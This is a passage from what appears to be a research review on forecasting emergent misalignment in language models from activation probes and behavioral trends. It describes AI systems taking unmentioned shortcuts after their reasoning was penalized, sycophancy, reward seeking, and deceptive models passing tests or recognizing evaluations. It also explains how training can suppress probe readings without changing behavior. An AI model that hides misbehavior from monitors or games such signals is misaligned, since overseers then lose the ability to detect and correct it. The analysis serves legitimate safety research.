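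The last step is a regression that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. To measure that rate, GPT-4o grades each checkpoint's answers to 72 open-ended questions. Nghiem and colleagues fit a separate regression for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so capability hardly varies within a fit and the regression has no term for S. Their main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the calibration checkpoints into groups with similar readings, then predicts a new checkpoint's rate as the average rate of the group it falls into.

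The calibration data came from 48 fine-tuning runs on insecure code, harmful requests, bad medical advice and ordinary mathematics. The test used 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other datasets. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

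| Input to the regression | Dangerous missed | Safe flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, boosted trees | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Main axis of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main components of the raw activation shift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
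| Total size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

For most of the alternatives, the table shows results from whichever type of regression missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints, which favors the alternatives. The choice of traits also matters. The random forest missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints with seven directions for unrelated concepts such as formality and humor, and 43.9% with seven random directions.

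The monitor may work with fewer than seven traits. Using only the calibration data, the researchers removed traits one at a time until only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility remained, and these three reproduced the full monitor's results. Another set of three, also chosen on calibration data, missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint. A small set can therefore work, but it is hard to know in advance which one will.

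The behavioral labels seem sound. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the final checkpoints of all 36 runs, it gave each the same dangerous or safe label as GPT-4o had. The monitor's results also matched those of a separate safety test, which used different questions and scoring, 96.4% of the time.

The held-out test was easier than it looks from the number of checkpoints. All 24 runs on two of the datasets, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, became dangerous, and all 12 runs on the third, a set of number sequences, stayed safe. The misinformation data also included medical advice, which was in the monitor's calibration data. When the researchers left out each calibration dataset in turn, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe checkpoints) was only 71.7%. The random forest's advantage over boosted trees is also uncertain, because the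 two had almost the same balanced accuracy in this test.

A more basic gap is that none of the alternatives in the table uses behavior. The main test doesn't show whether the seven numbers improve on the previous checkpoint's misalignment rate, or even on the number of training steps so far.

### Why the alarm rarely comes early

Nghiem and colleagues measured a mean lead time of only 0.4 training steps across the 24 dangerous runs, with alarms ranging from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. The alarm came early in four runs and late in four, so the monitor mainly detects onset.

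In the breakdown of errors by model, all four early alarms were on risky financial advice, three in Llama and one in Qwen. They account for all five "false" alarms (the Qwen run had two), and the four late alarms account for all four missed checkpoints. The error rates and the lead times therefore count the same events in two ways. By this scoring, a perfect monitor would have a lead time of zero in every run, because any earlier alarm would count as a mistake.

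The regression has the same bias. The researchers fitted it to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint as the activations, so it learned to estimate the present. To forecast, they would fit the rate at a later checkpoint, say three readings ahead:

rate at step k + 30 = f(drift at step k, rate at step k)

The researchers already have the data to test whether the drift still reduces the error once the formula includes the current rate. If it does, the monitor would fully qualify as a leading indicator.

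Even the few early alarms are hard to interpret because the behavioral test is coarse. With 72 gradable answers, the 6% threshold falls between four and five bad answers. The standard error at that rate is nearly three percentage points, so one unlucky answer can move the apparent crossing by one checkpoint, the full length of a ten-step lead.

A detector without lead time can still save money. Running 115 prompts through the model once is much cheaper than generating answers and having another model grade them. A developer could run the detector at every checkpoint and run the behavioral test only when the detector fires.

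### The monitor needs dangerous examples

The matched experiment on extreme sports is the best evidence that the monitor responds to harmful content and not just to training. Benign training also moved the activations a long way, but the monitor then predicted a misalignment rate only 21% as high as after dangerous training in Llama, and 39% as high in Qwen. Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed six of the 96 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged two of the 216 safe ones. The six it missed had true misalignment rates between 6% and about 8%, and four of them were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

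Nghiem and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the example of the three clean tests. They removed every advice dataset from the calibration data and tested the monitor on advice. It missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints with the extreme-sports runs still included and 68.0% without them.

| Model | Dangerous examples, with extreme sports | Missed | Dangerous examples, without it | Missed |
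|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 5.1% | 3 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 1.0% | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 31.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 6.5% | 0 | 100% |

The forecasts for Mistral barely got worse because it had already misbehaved often after training on code and harmful requests. The topic of the calibration data apparently matters less than whether it contains enough misbehavior, although removing a dataset also changes the mix in other ways. The random forest makes the problem worse because it can only average the rates in its calibration data. If no calibration checkpoint has a rate above 6%, the forest cannot predict a higher one, however far the activations move.

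Calibrating a monitor is awkward for a developer whose models behave well. If a disposition has never appeared, the developer would have to produce it on purpose, for example by fine-tuning copies of the model on harmful data, and then hope that it would give similar internal readings if it arose by accident.

### Moving the monitor to other models and runs

When conditions change, the monitor's ranking of checkpoints usually degrades less than its alarm threshold does. When the researchers had another model reword the prompts that define the traits, AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of missed checkpoints rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. The threshold also fits poorly after full fine-tuning, probably because drift levels off within ten steps, whereas it builds up over about 60 steps under the lighter training method.

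On new architectures, the results depend on the type of regression. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and boosted trees missed 94.5%. Plain linear regression missed only 34.5%, although it had done worst on familiar models. For their forecaster, which uses training data, Chen, Lee and colleagues also chose a linear combination, because more flexible methods fitted the weaker models closely but generalized worse to stronger ones.

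Longer training causes a different problem, because harmless drift accumulates. On benign runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main axis wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues fixed this by adding a long benign run to the calibration data and giving the regression two more inputs, the training step and the drift per step. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice, and its false-alarm rate on the benign runs was zero for three models and 2.8% for Gemma. This is a small example of an internal measure working better when combined with training time. Giving the alarm all seven traits plus the step made it less reliable, and the linear version gave false alarms on 95% of Llama's benign checkpoints.

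The monitor fails when the starting model is already misaligned. In nine such runs it never fired, whatever the threshold. This is probably because it measures drift from the starting model, so a model that starts misaligned and stays that way shows none. Recalibration didn't really solve this. With the danger threshold anywhere from 5% to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or not. With the threshold at 22%, it missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. A developer who wants to use this kind of monitor on a new version of a model therefore needs good behavioral evidence about the version that training starts from.

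Some internal signals have proved unreliable even as detectors. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also in the reverse order. They tracked the size of the training updates and sudden turns in the direction the added weights were moving. Earlier researchers had reported such a turn at the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues found one at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the misalignment scores, and later phases showed many peaks whether the model was getting better or worse.

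These measure weights in a single model, so they don't contradict the trait-space results. The total size of the weight change was also one of the weakest inputs Nghiem and colleagues tried, missing about half of the dangerous checkpoints.

The study also shows that behavioral data can mislead a forecast. At first, training on about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further bad training. The researchers later noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A regression fitted to the first runs would have partly reflected answer length.

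### Testing behavior at every checkpoint

Early stopping, as used in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, needs only frequent behavioral tests, so it is a baseline for any internal measure. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and gave each one 240 neutral sentence openings to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored three completions of each opening. As a control, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two copies as emergent misalignment.

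Two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did with only one. For each of these seven runs, the researchers found the last checkpoint with no statistically significant gap and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Last safe step (of 40) | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
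| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven cases, a developer could have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task learning by stopping training early. The safe stopping step varies a great deal, even between two seeds of the same model, so developers have to test each run instead of copying a fixed stopping rule from an earlier one.

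This plan needs no lead time, because if the behavioral test catches the change one checkpoint late, the developer still has the previous checkpoint. Early warning within a run is worthwhile mainly when the model can do damage during training, when the behavioral test is too expensive to repeat, or when the model may behave differently because it recognizes the test. Finding no significant gap also doesn't establish that the model is safe, since 720 completions can be too few to detect a small change.

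The plan worked badly on medical data. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice in that experiment became misaligned on the same sentence openings, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. No checkpoint kept 90% of the task learning without misalignment. The researchers suggest that reckless medical advice overlaps with the harm to people that the benchmark measures, so the model can't learn one without the other. An internal monitor might detect the change sooner, but it couldn't separate the two either.

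The same experiments offer some evidence for the other term in the combined model. The misalignment gap correlated with parameter count at 0.67 across 13 models trained on code, and at 0.90 for the medical data. Only models above 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code. Size isn't the same as the capability factor S, and with so few very large models, DeepSeek-V3.1 could account for much of the correlation. But a monitor calibrated only on small models, as the trait-space monitor was, can't account for such an effect.

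No study seems to have compared the trait-space monitor with frequent behavioral tests on the same fine-tuning runs and with the same budget. That comparison would be more useful to a developer than another AUROC score.

### Does the history of a run help?

Combining a probe of today's checkpoint with a behavioral trend adds information about the model's past. This doesn't improve the forecast if the model's present state already contains everything relevant. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested this on small networks trained on artificial tasks.

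The main experiment tested a short-range forecast. The researchers trained a copy of a checkpoint for 100 updates on a new task and measured how quickly its error fell. One model predicted this from 748 measurements of the original checkpoint, such as weight sizes and gradients. Another also received a compact summary of the training history. The researchers had decided beforehand that adding history would have to reduce prediction error by at least 10% to count as a success, but it increased the error by 21.4%. The 90% interval ran from 91.9% worse to 8.1% better. A more conservative version of the history model did about as well as the model without history, so the original history model had probably overfitted.

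In the second experiment, the researchers forecast further ahead, predicting the final error in 1,560 runs of up to 240 epochs. The simplest forecast based on the present was that the error would stay the same.

| Epochs seen | Reduction in forecast error from using history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30.3% | 15.8% to 39.4% |
| 24 | 20.9% | 5.3% to 30.9% |
| 48 | 0.8% | −19.8% to 15.2% |

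Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps only while the current state isn't yet informative about the target. They formed this interpretation after seeing the results and make no claim about language models. If it also holds for them, a forecaster should rely on past trends early in a run or for a distant version, and on current readings when the behavior is close in time. Anyone testing an internal measure would also need to state how far ahead they are forecasting for the test to be fair, because the result could differ between forecasts ten steps ahead and a whole release ahead.

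Two of the study's methods are worth copying. Before interpreting the negative result, the researchers checked that their measurement could detect changes they had deliberately made to the network. They also estimated that they would need roughly 200 to 280 test histories to reliably detect a 10% improvement, and they had six. The number for language models will differ, but a developer with seven versions of a model is unlikely to settle the question alone.

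### The missing study

Two studies come close to a joint forecast in different ways. In the first, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the activations of the open model OLMo 3 7B whether it would answer benchmark questions correctly. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the end of pretraining. A probe trained near the end, at step 1,400,000, had a final AUROC of 0.778. At least one type of probe can therefore keep most of its accuracy through much further training, but the AUROC of a second type, which adjusted the model's own weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568.

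Those probes measure a capability, and they read the later checkpoint's own activations, so the checkpoint has to exist first. Some of the stability may also come from the questions, since those that are hard at one checkpoint tend to be hard at the next. The method does save time. An evaluation that took about 47 minutes by generating answers took about three with the probe.

The other study, by Chen, Lee and colleagues, is the closest in design. Its forecaster predicts the dispositions of stronger models from results on weaker ones. The inputs include past behavior but no internal measurements.

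One of its results supports using a fitted regression to combine internal readings with behavior. When the researchers gave the forecaster's four inputs to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a probability, it ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were much less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.206, which is worse than the score from always forecasting the average rate.

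The missing study would need a series of model versions with public weights, and it would have to run the same behavioral test and take the same internal measure on each. The researchers would fit the combined forecasting model on the earlier versions and on deliberately misaligned copies of them. Before testing the next version, they would publish two forecasts of its behavior, one based only on capability and past behavior and one that also used the internal reading. The next version's activations wouldn't exist yet, so they would have to forecast the reading too or take it from an early checkpoint of the new model. Using the checkpoint is probably better, because they would then measure the reading and extrapolate only the behavior.

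## What must hold for a forecast to reach more capable models

Researchers have tested internal monitors mostly on checkpoints and models similar to those they used for calibration. A developer would want a combined forecast to cover the next, more capable model, and extending it that far depends on four premises:

1. The internal measure picks out the same concept in the stronger model.
2. Its relation to behavior stays the same.
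3. Training has not selected against the signal, meaning that it hasn't lowered the reading while leaving the behavior in place.
4. The internal and behavioral evidence don't fail for the same reason.

A forecast can fit every existing model and still be badly wrong about the next one if any of these is false.

### The same concept in both models

Psychologists have a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to two groups. If one group scores higher, its members may have more of the trait, or they may understand the questions differently. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same trait in the same way in both groups. The standard model of an answer is

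answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the loading as the direct effect of the trait on the answer, and the intercept as the expected answer from someone with an average level of the trait. Psychologists test for three increasingly strict levels of invariance, which *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* uses to compare Polish and American respondents. The last column of the table shows what each level requires of a probe.

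| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers can then compare | Requirement for a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | which questions reflect which trait | no scores yet | the direction tracks the concept in both models |
| Metric | the loadings as well | correlations with other measures | the reading rises equally fast with the concept |
| Scalar | the intercepts as well | average scores | equal readings mean equal amounts of the concept |

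A fixed alarm threshold requires scalar invariance. Suppose that in the older models the probe's reading equals 0.1 + 0.5 × the concept's strength, and the alarm goes off at a reading of 0.6, when the strength is 1. If a new model has the same slope but an intercept of −0.2, the alarm goes off only at a strength of 1.6. The probe still ranks examples in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change. This may be why the trait-space monitor's alarm threshold was a poor fit for fully fine-tuned models.

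The direction itself can also rotate during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be an answer's trait score and ω the factor by which a training update multiplies the answer's probability. Then

change in average score = covariance(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The covariance, or selection term, measures the change from answers with the trait becoming more or less common. The other term, transmission, measures the change from the same answer getting a different score because the network now represents it differently.

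Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and score 1 along some direction, while the rest score 0. An update makes the sycophantic answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, so selection adds 0.10 to the average score. If the direction also rotates so that the same sycophantic answers score only 0.7, transmission subtracts 0.18. The average score falls from 0.50 to 0.42 even though the share of sycophantic answers has risen from 50% to 60%.

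Soubki and colleagues kept each text's score fixed during training by measuring features at layer 12 of a small Qwen model and training only the later layers. For the 15 features they tracked, the selection term correlated at 0.98 with the measured change from step to step. They acknowledge that freezing layers may be impractical in real training and recommend checking or recalibrating safety-relevant measures across checkpoints.

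A developer can refit the direction in the new model as soon as an early checkpoint exists, because refitting takes only contrasting prompts, not examples of misbehavior. The forecaster also needs a rule for choosing the layer, since the best layer can shift with model size. But refitting doesn't determine the new loading or intercept. Psychologists estimate these by asking several questions about each trait, and a forecaster could similarly build several probes for one concept from different sets of prompts.

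Psychologists often check this with the congruence coefficient, the cosine between two groups' lists of loadings. They usually treat 0.95 or higher as nearly identical and 0.85 to 0.94 as fairly similar. With only a few probes, this standard is too lenient. If three probes have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the old model and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 in the new one, the coefficient is still 0.91, although the third probe has almost stopped working.

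### The same relation to behavior

A stronger model might represent a concept the same way a weaker one does but act on it differently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether internal measurements on familiar inputs could predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar ones.

They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither, so a model could classify them all correctly using either rule. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. "(())" satisfies both rules, but "))((" satisfies only the counting rule. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where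 the rules disagree, most models clustered around one rule or the other, and a small group looked only at the first symbol.

The researchers then examined the models' attention using only familiar strings. In some models, at least one attention head distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. When two-layer and three-layer models were considered separately, the pattern held within each group. An experiment on 79 models that turn English statements into questions gave a similar result.

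Next, they removed these patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Models with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if the head helped to apply it. But models with another type, called sign-matching heads, followed the rule more often. Sign-matching heads therefore predicted the nesting rule even though they worked against it. An internal measure can be useful for forecasting even if it doesn't cause the behavior, so a failed steering experiment is not enough reason to discard it.

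However, a relation that isn't causal may depend on how researchers trained the models. A quarter of the sign-matching heads reversed their preference on the unfamiliar strings. Weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn the nesting rule but three-layer models more likely to learn the counting rule. Weight decay is a training setting, not an internal measure, but a forecaster who had studied it only in two-layer models would have wrongly predicted its effect in three-layer models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on hundreds of models and simple tasks with known rules, and that individual attention heads may matter less in larger models.

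A recent finding in language models also didn't carry over. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward seeking, in which a model comes to care about whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. They taught checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run what a grader likes and what some other authority likes, then tracked which one the model tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. This was one attempt, made during a training course, and it concerns behavior, not an internal measurement. Still, it is a reason to check a relation in a second model family before relying on it.

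A forecaster can test in advance whether a relation holds in more capable models by fitting it on weaker models and checking it on stronger ones. Chen, Lee and colleagues did this for their prediction method based on training data, which had an AUROC of 0.801 on the stronger models. Some relations therefore do hold in stronger models, at least over the range they tested. An internal measure should have to pass the same test.

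### No selection against the signal

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which training weakened a warning signal, though the signal was in a model's written reasoning and not its activations. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning text. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

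Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

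If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In that case the behavior got worse, though anyone counting the terms would have seen a large improvement.

This applies to activations only by analogy, because the penalty scored the text directly, whereas ordinary training doesn't score activations. A model may also need to represent a shortcut internally in order to take it, even if it doesn't need to write about it. Activations are therefore probably harder to suppress by accident than text, but nobody has shown that it can't happen.

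The risk is greater if developers use the probe in training. Soubki and colleagues suggest reducing an unwanted trait by subtracting a multiple of its score from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

Training a model to lower its score for a disposition is sensible if the score comes from a behavioral test. If the score comes from the forecaster's own probe, training rewards the model for lowering the probe's reading, whether or not the disposition changes.

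Choosing between finished models has the same effect, but milder. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates and releases the one with the lowest reading, and the reading correlates with the disposition at 0.6. The lowest of ten readings averages about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, but the chosen model's disposition averages only about 0.9 below. A developer who takes the reading at face value will think the model is safer than it is.

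Training can also change a trait that it doesn't directly reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question included a suggestion from a user. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine runs ended with the model following almost every wrong suggestion. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, none did. An internal signal could presumably weaken in the same way if it happened to occur with low-reward answers.

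The best protection is to keep some probes out of both training and model selection and compare their readings with those from the probes developers use. If readings improve only on the probes in use, the developer has probably trained the model to lower those readings rather than to behave better.

### Separate causes of failure

Combining two kinds of evidence helps much less if both tend to miss the same models. Suppose a behavioral test and an internal monitor each miss 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous models get past both. But if 5% of dangerous models get past both because they recognize the test, and the other misses are independent, the combined miss rate is about 5.3%.

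Internal measurements and behavioral trends can share weaknesses. Researchers may collect both on the same artificial prompts, calibrate both on the same deliberately misaligned models, or rely on the same AI grader to label the answers. The two kinds of evidence may then agree partly because of how they were measured rather than because of the model's disposition. Psychologists call this effect common-method variance.

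Campbell and Fiske proposed a check for this in 1959, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations. A sycophancy probe should correlate more strongly with a behavioral test of sycophancy than with a deception probe. The persona-vector study ran part of this check by comparing matching vectors with mismatched ones.

Internal readings and behavioral results can both mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. A developer can remove this shared weakness by taking internal readings from ordinary use, where there is no test, and behavioral results from constructed scenarios. Ordinary use may contain few opportunities for serious misbehavior, so the developer still needs internal readings from the scenarios as well. A large difference between the two sets of readings would be a useful warning.

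### How wide the forecast is with five or six versions

A forecast fitted to a developer's own series would be very uncertain even if all four premises held. Suppose five successive versions cheat in 4%, 9%, 8%, 14% and 15% of runs. A straight line explains 89% of the variation, which looks like a strong trend. The 95% prediction interval for a later version is

forecast ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

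Here n is the number of versions, x is the number of the version to forecast, x̄ is the average of the version numbers xᵢ already seen, and s measures the scatter around the line. The multiplier t is larger when there are fewer data points. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the sixth version's result is 18%, almost exactly as forecast.

| Versions seen | Version forecast | t | Forecast | 95% interval |
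|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | sixth | 3.18 | 18.1% | 10.1% to 26.1% |
| 5 | seventh | 3.18 | 20.8% | 11.5% to 30.1% |
| 6 | seventh | 2.78 | 20.7% | 15.0% to 26.5% |

A forecast for the sixth version based on the first five is compatible with either a clear improvement on the fifth or a much higher rate of cheating. The forecast interval also assumes that the linear trend continues, so a change in training methods could easily put the sixth version outside it.

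Adding an internal reading to the regression doesn't always narrow the forecast interval. With five versions, the extra coefficient raises t from 3.18 to 4.30, so the reading has to reduce the scatter s by at least 26% to keep the interval from getting wider.

### Forecasting rare behaviors

Developers can reduce the noise in each version's result by measuring probabilities instead of counting bad acts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query can have a small but measurable p even if its first hundred answers are harmless.

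Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every query in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a line, log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, which predicts that the upper ends of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes. The line means that −log p for the riskiest query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.034% and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 1.8%. In natural logarithms, −log p has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, p is about 14% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 37% for the riskiest in 100,000.

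Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* tested this approach on dangerous chemical and biological information. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. On multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and models copying themselves elsewhere, the average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

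*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a related formula for the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above some threshold τ:

P(highest risk > τ) = 1 − P(one query's risk ≤ τ)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one in a set of 10,000 does so is 63%.

None of this gives a forecast for the next model, because each p is a property of a query and a particular model. A new model can change every p, and therefore a and b. Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down, and in that analogy a new model would be a different lake. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they note that users may take models into new settings. This is especially likely with more capable models.

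The method could still improve a behavioral trend. Even if no version misbehaved in testing, a developer could estimate each version's highest risk and plot those estimates instead of zeros, though the trend would still have only five or six points.

### The case for behavioral trends alone

Some researchers would leave out the internal measures because they think a model's conduct on ordinary tasks is the best guide to its conduct when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) quotes this assumption in the headline of a news story on AI cheating, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

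There is a good case for relying on behavioral tests to forecast dispositions. They measure what developers care about, whereas an internal measure has to be calibrated on behavioral labels, so errors in the labels carry over to it. Behavioral methods also have the better record. Predictions from observational scaling laws held up in a preregistered test on capabilities, and no internal measure has yet done the same for a disposition. There is also some experimental evidence linking behavior at low stakes to behavior at high stakes, since models fine-tuned to cheat on tasks where cheating does little harm also cheated more where it would do serious harm.

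The weakness is still the assumption that models act the same way in tests as in use. That assumption is reasonable for common behaviors that models don't hide, such as cheating on coding tasks, but much less safe for behaviors that a model might conceal.

### The case for mechanistic understanding

Hubinger, whose team later built the sleeper agent, argued in 2023 that behavioral tests are the wrong basis for judging alignment, because a deceptive model would try to pass them and testers would have to outwit a capable model. He thought preventing deception during training might be easier than detecting it afterward. He therefore proposed evaluating whether developers understand what kind of model they have produced and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models.

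A follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, supports keeping behavioral tests and explains why they can be expected to work for capabilities. A model may be able to fake good intentions easily, but hiding an ability would be much harder while developers are training it to show that ability.

Applied to forecasting, the argument is that a correlation between a probe and a behavior can break without warning unless forecasters know why it exists. This is a serious objection to the combined forecast, because the trait-space monitor and similar methods rely on correlations that nobody can fully explain.

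It is hard to show that anyone has the required understanding. Hubinger considered causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by replacing the parts of a computation that the explanation treats as irrelevant. He pointed out that a useless explanation can pass if it treats the whole network as relevant. The test also covers only a chosen set of inputs, so, like behavioral tests, it may show little about rare situations.

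In the parentheses experiments, removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. These two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a causal account based on familiar strings would have been a poor guide to which patterns mattered on unfamiliar ones.

Full understanding may be more achievable than researchers once thought. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% had one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa describes the broader conclusion as a working hypothesis. But even a complete account of today's model would not let us forecast its successor without a theory of how training produces such neurons. Requiring full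 understanding would therefore rule out forecasts for now, which seems worse than having uncertain ones with known weaknesses.

### Forecasting from the training pipeline

Researchers proposed developmental cognitive interpretability in 2026 to supply part of that theory. They want to describe models by their goals, preferences and motivations, which they treat as hidden variables that are useful if they predict behavior. They aim to learn how each stage of training changes these variables, then predict a model's behavior from its training pipeline before anyone trains it.

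The agenda assumes that behavior in unfamiliar situations has some structure and that a few interpretable variables can capture it. It also assumes that information about training is enough to predict how these variables change, and that relations learned from similar AIs carry over to new training pipelines and new situations.

The researchers tested this on simple agents in mazes. They trained each agent to reach one kind of object and then another, such as black pluses followed by red circles. They then made it choose between pairs of objects drawn from 24 combinations of color and shape. There are 276 such pairs, but 24 values, one per combination, described the choices well:

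P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(value of B − value of A))

If A's value is one unit higher than B's, the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. The researchers could predict these values from the order of training, including for held-out training sequences.

This approach doesn't require a probe to work in the new model, so it avoids the problems of rotating directions and suppressed signals. But it still works only if relations learned from existing models hold in stronger ones. The researchers say they have not yet shown directly that this works in language models. The forecaster by Chen, Lee and colleagues is perhaps the closest evidence, because it relies mainly on training data and extends to stronger models.

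Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that a vocabulary closer to the dynamics of training would help researchers predict models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Measuring such a pressure is easier than forecasting its effect over a whole run. Soubki and colleagues call the Price equation a form of accounting because they need the updated model to calculate the change. A forecast would also need a rule for how the selection term changes during training. In their experiment, a feature's correlation with reward before training generally predicted whether the feature would rise or fall. But the features leveled off after about three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept improving, so extending the initial trend would have greatly overestimated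 how much the features changed.
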